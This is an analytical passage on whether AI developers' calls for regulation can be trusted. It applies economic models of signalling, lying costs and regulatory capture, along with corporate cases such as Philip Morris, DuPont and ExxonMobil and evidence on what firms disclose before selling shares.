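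A developer with an unusually capable model in its lab has a similar problem. A detailed warning to lawmakers would also show competitors what is possible, and they might hurry to catch up. Jiang describes a related economic model by Gigler, in which a manager wants investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news, and so discloses only a range. A developer that gives vague warnings may therefore be protecting its secrets rather than inventing the danger.

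### Advice against interest

If a developer that dislikes regulation asks for a rule anyway, lawmakers have good reason to listen. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, draws on a 1985 model by the political scientist Randall Calvert to argue that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can give a leader information that a neutral adviser's cannot.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a rule is necessary. A neutral expert supports the rule in 80% of the cases where it is necessary and 20% of those where it is not, so the expert's support should raise her estimate to 80%. A developer that dislikes regulation would support it in only 40% of the cases where it is necessary and 2% of those where it is not. The developer's support should raise her estimate to about 95%, because the rule is necessary in 40 of every 42 cases where the developer supports it.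 The developer's opposition is much weaker evidence and should lower her estimate only to 38%.

If she votes for rules only when she is at least 90% sure, the neutral expert can never change her vote, but the developer can. Calvert showed that, for such reasons, a rational decision maker may benefit from seeking advice that leans towards her initial view.

All of this depends on the legislator being right about what the developer wants. Suppose the rule would hurt the developer's competitors, so the developer would support it in 90% of the cases where it is necessary and 80% of those where it is not. Its support should then raise her estimate that the rule is necessary only to 53%. If she still mistakenly believes the developer is reluctant to support the rule, her estimate will rise to 95% and she will vote for it, so a developer that understands this has a motive to look reluctant.

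Cukierman and Tommasi studied the same effect in politics in *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1995). Richard Nixon had a long anti-communist record when he opened relations with China, and Menachem Begin, a hawk, gave up the Sinai peninsula for peace with Egypt. In their model, voters know less than the government about what a policy will achieve. When a left-wing government proposes a right-wing policy, voters have less reason to suspect an ideological motive. As a result, right-wing parties are more likely to carry out moderate right-wing policies, but left-wing parties are more likely to carry out extreme right-wing ones.

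Cukierman and Tommasi conclude that credibility depends on the combination of policymaker and policy. A developer might therefore be credible when it asks for audits of its own models but much less credible when it asks for limits on the open models that compete with them.

In Cukierman and Tommasi's (1998) model, voters cannot be sure whether a surprising proposal reflects new facts or a change inside the party, so a government cannot credibly convey everything it knows.

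Lawmakers face the same uncertainty about developers. Suppose a developer that has always wanted a rule of strictness 2 on a ten-point scale now asks for 7. If a lawmaker thinks the facts and the developer's interests are equally likely to have changed, she should attribute about half of the five-point increase to the facts. If she is certain that its interests haven't changed, she will attribute the whole increase to the facts, and she will be badly wrong if the developer has just realised that the stricter rule would hurt its rivals.

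Much of the September argument was a disagreement of this sort. Sacks expected audits to favour large companies, so he saw Anthropic's call for them as self-serving. Someone who thinks audits would mainly restrain Anthropic would see the same call as a statement against the company's own interest.

The comparison with politicians also makes developers' support look slightly more credible than it is. An incumbent in this model who wins the election has to carry out the proposal, and Cukierman and Tommasi point out that this makes the proposal a costly signal rather than cheap talk. A developer, however, can ask for a rule and lobby against it the following month.

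### When lying has a price

In practice, most statements carry some burden for the speaker. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats cheap talk as one end of a range, with disclosures that cannot be false at the other. In between, speakers can lie, but they may be penalized if someone checks, they may have to work to falsify evidence, and many people dislike lying. These burdens can separate honest speakers from dishonest ones because they fall mainly on false statements.

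Suppose the developer advising the legislator has a bias b of 0.3, which is too large for cheap talk to convey anything. Now add a penalty of k times d² for exaggerating by an amount d, and assume for the moment that the scale has no ends. The developer exaggerates until the penalty for going further would outweigh the gain, which happens at d = b/k. If k is 3, it overstates the right level by 0.1. A legislator who knows this subtracts 0.1 and recovers the right level. The developer gains nothing by exaggerating, but it keeps doing so because she would subtract 0.1 from an honest figure too.

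A real scale has a top, and a developer whose honest answer is already close to it has little room to exaggerate. Kartik finds that the highest claims therefore bunch together, however strong the deterrent to lying. Developers' statements about their own commitment may have reached this point. If every company says safety is its highest priority, the most committed one can't set itself apart by making a stronger claim.

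Damage to reputation is one kind of lying cost. Suppose a developer would gain $5 million by misleading a committee about its test results, and its credibility with the committee, which it would lose if exposed, is worth $40 million over the coming years. Lying pays if the chance of exposure is below one in eight. If the developer expects to need the committee less, so that its credibility is worth only $10 million, lying pays at any chance below one in two.

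As with public promises, this works only if someone can eventually check the claim. A developer takes a risk if it falsely reports that its model passed a particular test, but almost none if it says it would welcome sensible regulation, because it can always decide that the proposed regulation isn't sensible.

Legal liability has the same limits. Securities law can make it expensive to mislead investors, but Jiang notes that a safe-harbour provision reduces the legal risk of lying for managers who forecast earnings. Lawmakers can also make lying riskier by asking developers for test results instead of opinions and by taking their testimony under oath.

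## Why might a firm with no safety commitment want regulation?

In the earlier audit bill example, endorsing was risky for an uncommitted firm because the bill would cost it $60 million. Other rules would make such a firm money, and it would endorse them even if nobody took the endorsement as a sign of commitment.

In 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) recalls that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and occasionally feared that he would succeed in getting rid of them. He compares them to bootleggers, who support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they can then sell more of their own liquor. Baptists lobby vigorously for the same laws on moral grounds. This gives politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, so the bootleggers don't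 have to explain why they want them.

By the same logic, the sincerity of safety advocates who back an AI bill is weak evidence of why a company also backs it. The company might have any of five profit motives for doing so.

| Motive | How the firm gains | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | Competitors pay more to comply, so the firm can charge more or win customers | The firm complies more cheaply than its rivals and fights exemptions for them |
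| Preemption | One federal rule replaces stricter or varied state laws | The firm drops its support if states may keep their laws |
| Limiting liability | Compliance becomes a defence in court | The firm asks for legal protection, or cites the rule when someone sues |
| Heading off harsher rules | A mild rule takes the place of a severe one | Support appears when a severe rule is likely and fades when the danger passes |
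| Reassuring customers | Buyers trust a regulated product more | The firm advertises that it is regulated but resists rules that would put buyers off |

A committed firm might also do some of these things. For example, it could sincerely prefer one good federal law to fifty state laws. The evidence in the last column can show a profit motive but can't rule out others.

### When does a costly rule pay?

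*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a large firm may want to raise its competitors' costs. A firm that tries to ruin competitors by cutting prices loses money at once and may never earn it back. If it raises their costs instead, they produce less, and the firm can immediately charge more or sell more, even if none of them closes. Regulation is one way to do this. A mandatory product standard may shut competitors out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

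The strategy pays if it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a large developer sells 100 million subscriptions at $20 each, and each costs $12 to supply, for a profit of $800 million. A new rule adds $1 per subscription to its costs and $4 to those of its smaller competitors, so they supply less. If the market price then rises by $2, the large developer earns $900 million on the same number of subscriptions. If customers have good alternatives and the price rises by only 50 cents, its profit falls to $750 million.

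An annual audit, by contrast, costs a competitor the same amount however much it sells. The audit therefore has little effect on prices unless it drives some firms out of the market or keeps new ones from entering. Sacks has this in mind when he calls audits a fixed cost that a giant company can absorb.

Salop and Scheffman add that a rule may raise profits even when it burdens all firms equally, if newcomers cannot easily enter the industry and customers will keep buying at higher prices.

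Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, modeled climate regulation and found that when two firms compete, a stricter rule raises one firm's profit only if it adds less than half as much to that firm's unit cost as to its rival's. Suppose the price starts at $100 and falls by $1 with each unit that either firm sells, and the firms have no costs except those the rule adds. Each earns $1,111 without the rule. If the rule adds $10 to the rival's unit cost and $4 to the firm's own, the firm's profit rises to $1,156. If it adds $6 to the firm's own cost instead, the firm's profit falls to $1,067, although the rival's falls further.

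The condition is easier to meet when there are more firms, but harder when foreign competitors do not have to comply. By Kennard's formula, in a market of five domestic firms, one of them gains when its added cost is below 80% of its rivals' average. Adding five foreign firms that do not have to comply lowers the threshold to 40% of the domestic rivals' average. American AI developers compete with Chinese open models, so a US law that did not cover those models would be a poor way to profit from rivals' costs.

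Kennard tested the theory on a bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2009, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. Kennard started with 8,216 publicly traded US companies, though missing data cut the two main samples to 2,722 and 531. A company counted as a supporter if it reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Kennard estimated the bill's cost to each company's competitors from the share of those competitors in areas that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves.

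When that share was one standard deviation above average, a company was about 70% more likely to lobby for the bill. For example, if 3% of companies normally lobbied for it, about 5% of these companies would. A company's own location made no clear difference. Kennard cautions that these are only correlations, and location is a rough guide to costs. But we would expect this pattern if companies cared less about their own costs than about how those costs compared with their competitors'.

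Share prices fitted the theory too. After the House vote, manufacturers' shares did worse than expected on average, but in many industries a minority of companies did better.

Companies do not always foresee that regulation will benefit them. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy requirement that the state's voters approved in 2004. It then discovered that the requirement was much harder on competitors with older gas plants. Xcel gained market share, and by 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter requirement.

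### Philip Morris asks for the FDA

Philip Morris was among the tobacco companies that sued the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it tried to regulate cigarettes, but from 2000 it aggressively pursued FDA regulation. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) studied internal documents released through lawsuits. They concluded that the reversal was part of a broad effort to make the company look responsible (UCSF, *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image*, 2005). The company's market research had found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

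In June 2009, Congress passed a tobacco law that Philip Morris wanted. It let the FDA regulate the contents and marketing of tobacco products and required new products to be approved before sale. Higgins (2009) reported in *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris* that the company had about 51% of the US market and its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, about 28%. Limits on advertising and new products make it harder for anyone to overtake the leader. Reynolds lobbied against the bill, and its spokeswoman said it was "certainly possible" that Philip Morris would gain an edge. Philip Morris denied this and said that everyone would have to meet the same high standards.

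Philip Morris's parent, Altria, accounted for $83 million of the $155 million that the tobacco industry had spent on lobbying since 2003, according to the Washington Examiner opinion column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* (2009). Those totals cover all the industry's lobbying, not just lobbying on this bill.

*Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) examined what the company got. The law stops states from setting their own standards for tobacco products, except on fire safety. It exempts products already on sale in February 2007 from approval, and it bans many flavourings but not menthol. But it also requires large graphic warnings and lets states regulate cigarette advertising again, which an earlier federal law had prevented. Glantz and colleagues were harsh critics of the compromise, but they also listed many strengths.

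They also describe older bargains that looked better for public health than they were. Congress required warning labels in 1965, and in return the companies got protection from state and local controls on cigarette advertising and a defence against smokers who sued them. In 1970 the industry gave up advertising on television and radio, which also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to carry. Those messages had been affecting viewers more than the cigarette advertisements had.

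The evidence on liability is more complicated. A 1998 Philip Morris legal paper proposed that government keep consumers informed about the risks of smoking. Glantz and colleagues read this as an attempt to shift responsibility away from the company. Higgins reported that the 2009 law contained no protection from lawsuits. Cigarette makers still argued later that the law ended a federal court's power over the racketeering case against them, according to CSP Daily News. The courts rejected the argument. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts that cigarette companies also challenged the graphic warnings in court and were still delaying them in December 2022.

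Reassurance is the best supported of the five motives here because the evidence comes from the company's own files. The evidence that Philip Morris wanted to hold back its competitors is strong but mostly circumstantial. Outsiders rarely have such files while a debate is going on. McDaniel and Malone published four years before the law passed, but they were reading papers the company had never meant to release.

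### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the case for regulation for more than a decade. In 1986 it publicly supported an international limit on production, and the following year governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

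DuPont stood to gain from an international limit on CFCs because it was well placed to develop substitutes. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless the law made CFCs scarce. An international limit would also bind foreign producers, whereas a purely American one would have put DuPont at a disadvantage to them.

But the science had also changed. In 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and by 1988 the evidence that CFCs caused it was much stronger. DuPont's interests and the evidence moved in the same direction at nearly the same time, so its change of position alone doesn't show which mattered more. A company can switch sides without a change of conscience or a hidden plan. Vormedal and Meckling (2023) argue in *How foes become allies* that a static view of business interests misses how companies can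 move from opposing rules to supporting them over several rounds of policymaking.

Whatever DuPont's reasons, the limits worked. Governments later strengthened them into a near-total phase-out, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

### ExxonMobil's carbon tax

ExxonMobil supported a tax on carbon emissions that never came close to passing. In January 2009, when the incoming Obama administration was planning a cap-and-trade system, Rex Tillerson, then the company's chief executive, publicly backed a carbon tax as an alternative. According to *Inside Exxon's playbook*, an investigation by Greenpeace's journalism unit, Unearthed, the tax would have spread the burden across the whole economy rather than concentrating it on fossil fuel companies. In 2013, after cap-and-trade had failed, Tillerson said he would not support introducing a carbon tax at that time.

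By 2021 Exxon was again describing itself as a supporter of a carbon tax. That May, an Unearthed reporter posing as a recruiter recorded Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist in Washington. McCoy said that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, but that "it gives us a talking point" and was an effective advocacy tool. He agreed when asked whether the company had calculated that the tax would never happen.

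ExxonMobil risked little by making the endorsement because it had almost no chance of changing the law. The endorsement also helped the company answer critics who asked what climate policy it supported, and in 2009 it gave the company a reason to oppose a bill that might pass.

ExxonMobil replied that it was firmly committed to carbon pricing and that McCoy had not helped to develop its policies. McCoy also thought he was talking to a recruiter, so he may have wanted to sound shrewd. But the timing of Tillerson's support and retreat backs up what McCoy said on the recording. *Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry's Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures* (2021), a memo by the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff, also found that four large oil companies had not matched their public support for carbon pricing with meaningful lobbying. In August 2021 the Climate Leadership Council,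 a pro-carbon-tax group that ExxonMobil had helped to found, suspended the company (Los Angeles Times, *Exxon booted from carbon tax alliance after lobbying scandal*, 2021).

BP, one of the four companies in the memo, had earlier done much more to support climate regulation. According to Kennard, it belonged to an industry group whose draft legislation became the model for the 2009 cap-and-trade bill. Helping to write a bill that passes the House is much riskier for an oil company than praising a tax that nobody has introduced.

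### The capture charge against AI developers

Critics such as Sacks and Vance suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation for similar reasons. Their charge rests on four claims:

- Compliance would burden smaller firms and makers of open models more than the companies asking for the rules.
- Those competitors take enough business from the leading developers, or soon could, to be worth burdening.
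- The leading developers have enough influence to get rules that suit them.
- They support the rules because of this advantage.

The usual reply to concerns about regulatory burdens is that the laws exempt small firms. This is a good answer for most start-ups, which don't have to pay for audits or safety frameworks because the main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is a weaker answer for a company that has just crossed that threshold. A $10 million compliance programme would take 2% of its revenue, compared with 0.02% for a company that earns $50 billion. Small firms can also suffer indirectly if they build on an open model whose developer stops releasing new versions because of the rules.

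The same laws bind Anthropic's main competitors, OpenAI and Google. Google can afford an audit at least as easily as Anthropic can. Fixed costs therefore give Anthropic no advantage over these rivals. It could still gain from a rule that slows the release of poorly tested models, if it already tests its own more thoroughly than they do. By Kennard's formula, a modest advantage could be enough in a market with several large firms.

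The claim about influence is easier to defend. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, regulators know less than the companies do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the outcome. But firms can influence rules without asking for more of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that in recent decades technology companies have very rarely lobbied for new regulatory barriers against competitors, and have more often exploited existing rules. That paper opposes a central AI regulator, so stressing the danger of capture by the industry would have helped its case. It instead treats pressure on the regulator from other groups that AI threatens, such as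 lawyers and universities, as the greater concern.

Defenders of the developers also point out that much of the industry fought these bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. If safety rules mainly protected giant companies, they should have welcomed it. Their opposition is good evidence that the bill did not favor large developers in general. It is weaker evidence about any company that supported the bill, since a law can favor one large company over another. Reynolds fought the tobacco law partly because Philip Morris might benefit.

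Even if the other three claims were true, they would not prove the claim about motive. A developer can know that a rule would help it against competitors and still support the rule mainly because it fears an accident. To prove the motive, critics would need evidence like Philip Morris's market research or Tillerson's retreat.

### Capture by weak rules

An industry can capture policy by getting too little regulation as well as by getting too much, which is what Sacks worries about. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 paper by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, is based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers considered, and 13 mentioned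 direct advocacy. The interviews took place before the state laws of 2025 and 2026, and they record what experts believed rather than what companies did. Still, they suggest that a company could praise regulation while capturing it, by weakening each bill as it came up.

A weak rule can even be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds general-purpose AI and a specialist, such as a healthcare company, that adapts it for sale. The developer decides how much safety to build in, and the specialist can then add more.

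In their basic example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the two firms share equally. Each firm's safety work costs it the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the finished product's safety level is 0.5. If a regulator makes the specialist responsible for reaching at least 0.4, a level the product already exceeds, the developer can stop doing safety work. The specialist must then supply all 0.4 itself before it can sell anything. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer's profit from safety rises from 0.19 to 0.20, while the specialist's drops from 0.19 to 0.04.

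Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this general form, some weak rule backfires whenever both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. A rule can backfire in their model only if it binds the specialist, so rules that bind only the general-purpose developer never do. A developer that urges lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models might therefore be trying to pass the safety work on to its customers.

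Stronger rules on both firms can make both better off. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, because neither can leave the work to the other. A developer that cared only about profit would prefer this pair of rules to the weak rule on specialists. But the model assumes that buyers pay for safety, so we can learn little from it about harm to people who are not customers.

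### Mixed motives

Most firms that support a rule probably have several reasons, and a commitment to safety can create a profit motive. If a developer has spent years testing its models because its leaders feared a catastrophe, complying with a testing law will cost it less than it costs a careless competitor. The developer would gain from the law, and outsiders who looked only at its costs could not distinguish it from a firm that had prepared for the law purely to get ahead.

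Suppose lawmakers think a developer is equally likely to be committed or uncommitted to safety. If a bill would hurt uncommitted firms, perhaps only 30% of them would endorse it, compared with 90% of committed firms. An endorsement should then raise the lawmakers' estimate that the developer is committed from 50% to 75%. If the bill would also hold back competitors, perhaps 85% of uncommitted firms would endorse it, and the estimate should rise only to 51%. With this profit motive, an endorsement is very weak evidence that a firm is committed, but it isn't evidence that the firm is uncommitted.

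Lawmakers can sometimes tell whether a developer supports a bill out of concern for safety or to burden competitors by changing the bill. If they exempt small firms, a developer that mainly wanted to burden those firms has less reason to support it, while one that fears accidents at the largest companies has almost as much reason as before. But in Kennard's model, making compliance cheaper for the weaker competitor can reduce the stronger firm's lobbying so much that the final rule is less strict. An exemption may also drive away a self-interested supporter whose backing the bill needs to pass.

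## What do firms disclose before they sell shares, and can it be trusted?

Like lawmakers, investors who buy newly issued shares are dealing with a company that knows more about itself than they do and wants them to think well of it. But investors can check much of what the company tells them, because auditors verify its accounts and courts can punish false statements. Economists have also studied thousands of share sales, which provide evidence on how companies behave when they have something to sell.

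### Why silence can look bad

A firm makes a voluntary disclosure when it publishes checkable information that no law requires it to publish. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that firms may disclose nearly all such information.

Suppose each firm has a quality score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and investors pay whatever they expect the score to be. A firm can publish its score or keep quiet, but it cannot publish a false one, because investors would find out. If every firm kept quiet, investors would pay 50 for each, so any firm above 50 would do better to publish. Investors would then know that the silent firms score between 0 and 50, and would pay only 25 for each. Firms above 25 would now publish too, which would cut the price of a silent firm to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until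 only a firm with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

Unravelling stops early if publishing is expensive, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose it costs 10, perhaps because the firm must pay an auditor or because rivals learn something useful. Firms that score below 20 then stay silent, and investors pay 10 for a silent firm, the average of the scores from 0 to 20. A firm that scores 15 would have only 5 left if it published, so it stays silent. A firm that scores 60 would have 50 left, so it publishes. In this example the cutoff is always twice the cost, so no firm publishes if the cost is 50 or more.

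Firms as a group would do better if none of them published. The average firm would then get 50. Here it gets 42, because four in five firms pay 10 to publish.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that firms can also keep quiet when investors cannot tell whether a firm has anything to publish. Suppose publishing is free again, but 100 firms out of 900 have never measured their quality. Of the other 800, the 200 that score below 25 keep quiet. Those 200 average 12.5, while the 100 unmeasured firms have an average quality of 50. Investors cannot tell the two groups apart, so they pay 25 for any silent firm, which is more than the 200 weak firms would get if they published their scores.

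An AI developer can hide worrying test results in the same way. If it publishes no results on whether its model could help someone build a weapon, outsiders can't tell whether the model did alarmingly well on the test or the developer never ran it. A law requiring every developer to run the test would therefore pressure them to publish the results, even if it did not require publication.

A developer could also promise in advance to publish the results, whatever they turn out to be. *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (Shroff, Sun and colleagues, 2013) quotes the accounting researchers Leuz and Verrecchia, who call such a promise a commitment. They distinguish it from a decision a firm makes after seeing the results, when it can still withhold the bad ones. AI safety reports can be published either way.

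Unravelling starts because the best firms can prove that they are the best. A developer cannot use cheap talk to prove that it sincerely wants regulation, so policy positions do not unravel as test results do. If nobody could check the scores in the example, every firm would claim 100 and investors would go on paying 50. Unravelling also requires the audience to agree on what counts as good news. A lawmaker may think worse of a developer that says nothing about an audit bill, while an investor who dislikes the bill may be relieved by the silence.

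Outsiders can check a few related facts, such as whether a company sent a governor a letter about a bill. If some developers publish their letters, the others' silence becomes more suspicious.

### What companies say in the months before a sale

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For a first offering, this is usually Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to investors.

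The Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to offer shares before it has filed a registration statement. As Shroff and colleagues explain, the SEC has come to treat almost anything that arouses public interest in the company as an offer, whatever the company intended. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping" and the restricted time the "quiet period", which companies generally assume lasts from when they first contemplate an offering until the sale is complete. Under the older guidance, a company might have broken the rule just by moving an existing advertising campaign from a trade journal to the Wall Street Journal.

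In 2005 the SEC relaxed these rules. A company may now communicate freely until 30 days before it files, as long as it does not mention the offering. An interview given 40 days before the filing can still break the rules if a newspaper prints it 20 days before. Large companies with a long record of public reporting may speak at any time, but private companies cannot qualify. The JOBS Act of 2012 also lets smaller "emerging growth companies" talk privately with investors for months before an IPO, according to W. P. Carey Magazine. In 2019 the SEC extended this permission to all companies.

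These rules don't stop a chief executive from writing about AI policy. But an essay that never mentions shares could still arouse interest in the company, so lawyers have reason to review anything executives publish close to a filing. A developer that stops commenting on a bill during those weeks may simply be following legal advice.

Researchers have asked whether companies use the months before a share sale to talk up the price. Much of the evidence concerns companies that are already publicly traded and sell more shares. Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, studied 41 small industrial firms that did so in 1992. Starting six months before the offering, the firms disclosed far more, especially where managers had the most choice about what to publish. The increase tended to be largest when existing shareholders were selling too. The law discouraged forecasts,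 and the firms did not make more of them.

Firms that had kept disclosing at a steady rate saw their share prices fall only slightly when they announced the offering, compared with those of similar firms that were not selling shares, and their prices did not move unusually afterwards. Firms that had suddenly disclosed much more saw their prices fall much further at the announcement and continue to do badly later. Lang and Lundholm suspected that these firms had hyped their shares, and that this may have helped them raise money more cheaply.

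We should compare what a developer says about regulation before an offering with what it said in earlier years. The timing of its latest request for audits matters less if it has asked for them since it was founded than if it first asked six months before selling shares.

The 2005 reform let companies say more before selling shares. Shroff and colleagues examined 792 share offerings by already public companies between 2003 and 2008, and matched each company with a similar one that was not selling shares. After the reform, companies issued about 36% more forecasts and 17% more press releases in the 90 days before they filed. In line with the law, large, well-known companies disclosed more right up to the filing, while the others did so only until 30 days before it.

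The extra announcements were disproportionately good news. If companies had used them to mislead investors, we would expect those that announced more good news to have worse returns over the 18 months after the offering, but they did not. Investors also seemed better informed. Part of the gap between buying and selling prices reflects traders' fear of dealing with someone who knows more, and that part fell by about 17%. Share prices typically drop by 2% to 3% when a company announces such an offering, and after the reform the drop was about 0.7 percentage points smaller.

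Shroff and colleagues caution that their test could have missed some hype because the sample was small. They also cite their other research, which found signs of hype before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on corporate reporting, and none afterwards. That may explain why Lang and Lundholm found hype and they did not.

Companies selling shares for the first time are a closer match for Anthropic and OpenAI, and their publicity seems to serve a different purpose. Dambra, Schonberger and Wasley (2024) found in *Creating visibility* that companies commonly issue press releases and appear at investor and industry conferences before filing a prospectus. An earlier draft, *Voluntary Disclosure and Firm Visibility* (2018), covers 569 IPOs between 2004 and 2014. The median company issued two press releases in the year before its prospectus, and about one in six attended an investor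 conference. Most releases were less than a page long, and their most common subject was the company's products.

Companies that issued more press releases had more analysts and journalists following them after the IPO. In the years after the 2005 reform, their offer prices also rose more between the filing and the sale. But once trading began, their shares were no less volatile and had no narrower a gap between buying and selling prices. The publicity apparently made investors aware of the companies but not much less uncertain about them. These companies did no worse than others in the year after the IPO, so there was no sign that the publicity was hype.

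An essay about the dangers of AI could have the same effect as a short press release about a product. It might draw investors' attention to the developer and lead them to read its prospectus, even if they learned nothing from the essay about the company's value.

### What goes into the prospectus

Companies have more reason to be careful in a registration statement than in a press release. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue the company and its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, over false statements and important omissions in the registration statement. Investors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Hanley and Hoberg (2011), in *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings*, explain that a successful suit requires both a flaw in the document and a loss, which counts only if the shares fall below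 the offer price.

A company might sell 100 million shares at $20 each and leave a serious problem out of its prospectus. If the problem becomes public and the shares fall to $14, investors could claim up to $600 million. If the company had sold the shares at $15, they could claim only $100 million. A company can therefore protect itself by disclosing more or by selling its shares at a lower price. The legal scholar Spindler compares the liability to a put option, a right to sell shares back at a fixed price, and warns that founders may respond to it by disclosing less.

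Investors who sue over an essay or interview mostly have to rely on the general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, and show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The same sentence is therefore riskier in a prospectus than in an essay. But even in a prospectus, companies get into trouble mainly for misstating facts, so a vague statement of support for regulation is almost as safe there as anywhere else.

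Liability also makes the list of risks in a prospectus hard to interpret. Once a company has named a risk, investors will struggle to argue that the company hid it. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to list every danger they can think of, often in wording borrowed from earlier prospectuses. *Political Money Contributions of U.S. IPOs* (Gounopoulos, Kallias and colleagues, 2017) quotes a warning from Facebook's S-1 that almost any technology company could have written: its brand might lose value if it could not protect its intellectual property. Likewise, a developer such as Anthropic has legal reasons to warn in its S-1 that AI could do catastrophic harm, whether or not its leaders are worried about it.

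However, *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (McClane, 2019) found that companies with more boilerplate in their IPO documents faced higher costs overall. McClane's preferred explanation is that companies use boilerplate as a substitute for producing information, since copying a standard paragraph saves them the work of finding out what is unusual about their own business.

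Researchers usually measure how much investors' uncertainty costs a company by how much its shares rise on their first day of trading. If a company sells shares at $20 and they close at $25, it could probably have sold them for more, and analysts say it underpriced them by 25%. Uncertain investors want a discount, so companies that inform them well should need to underprice less. This measure is imperfect because excitement about a company can also push up its shares on the first day. For instance, the companies that issued more press releases before their IPOs underpriced more.

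Hanley and Hoberg (2010), in *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses*, applied this measure to 1,750 US initial public offerings (IPOs) between 1996 and 2005. The average prospectus ran to nearly 34,000 words, about 18% of them on risks. For each prospectus, they counted how often 5,803 word roots appeared and predicted those counts from the prospectuses of other recent IPOs and earlier IPOs in the same industry. They classed the predictable part as standard content and departures from it as informative content.

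A one-standard-deviation increase in informative content was associated with an 8% reduction in underpricing, while the same increase in standard content was associated with a 4% rise. The link was strongest in the section where managers discuss the company's finances and prospects. Legal language made little difference, and marketing language made pricing less accurate.

Companies with more informative prospectuses also paid more to lawyers and auditors, which suggests they had investigated their business more thoroughly. This makes detail a somewhat costly signal. A developer can copy another's general warning about dangerous models, but it has to run a test before it can describe how its own models failed. However, Hanley and Hoberg's method could not show whether the details were true, and the companies that chose to give them may have differed in other ways.

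Specific plans for the money seem to reassure investors too. A prospectus has to say what the company will do with the proceeds, but some companies give an amount for each purpose and others give hardly any figures. *Disclosure of Intended Use of Proceeds and Underpricing in Initial Public Offerings* (Leone, Rock and Willenborg, 2007) found that companies that gave more dollar detail underpriced their shares less. An AI developer could state in its prospectus how much would go to safety testing. Investors and journalists could later compare that figure with what it spent, which they could not do with a promise to invest heavily in safety.

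The JOBS Act offers a different kind of evidence because it let some companies disclose less than before. *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public* (Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon, 2017) examined 312 emerging growth companies that filed for IPOs between April 2012 and April 2015. They underpriced their shares more than other companies did, but this was true only of the larger ones that had newly gained the right to disclose less. The emerging growth companies did not save on legal, accounting or underwriting fees. The greater underpricing fits the theory that investors pay less for a company that may be withholding information.

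### What companies leave out

Verrecchia's model predicts that some companies will accept a lower price for their shares to keep a secret, and many do. The SEC lets a company black out parts of its important contracts, such as prices and deadlines, if publishing them would help competitors. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, Floros and Johnson, 2016) found that about 40% of 2,199 companies did this when they went public between 1996 and 2011. The companies that did so tended to be young, spend heavily on research and operate in competitive industries.

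Underpricing averaged about 21%, and redaction added roughly seven percentage points. On a $1 billion offering, that is about $70 million the company could otherwise have raised. But over the next three years, the companies that redacted were more profitable than others in their industries and their sales grew faster, so for many of them secrecy was apparently worth the lost proceeds.

Investors can eventually tell from a secretive company's profits whether they were right to trust it, but lawmakers may never find out whether an AI model is dangerous.

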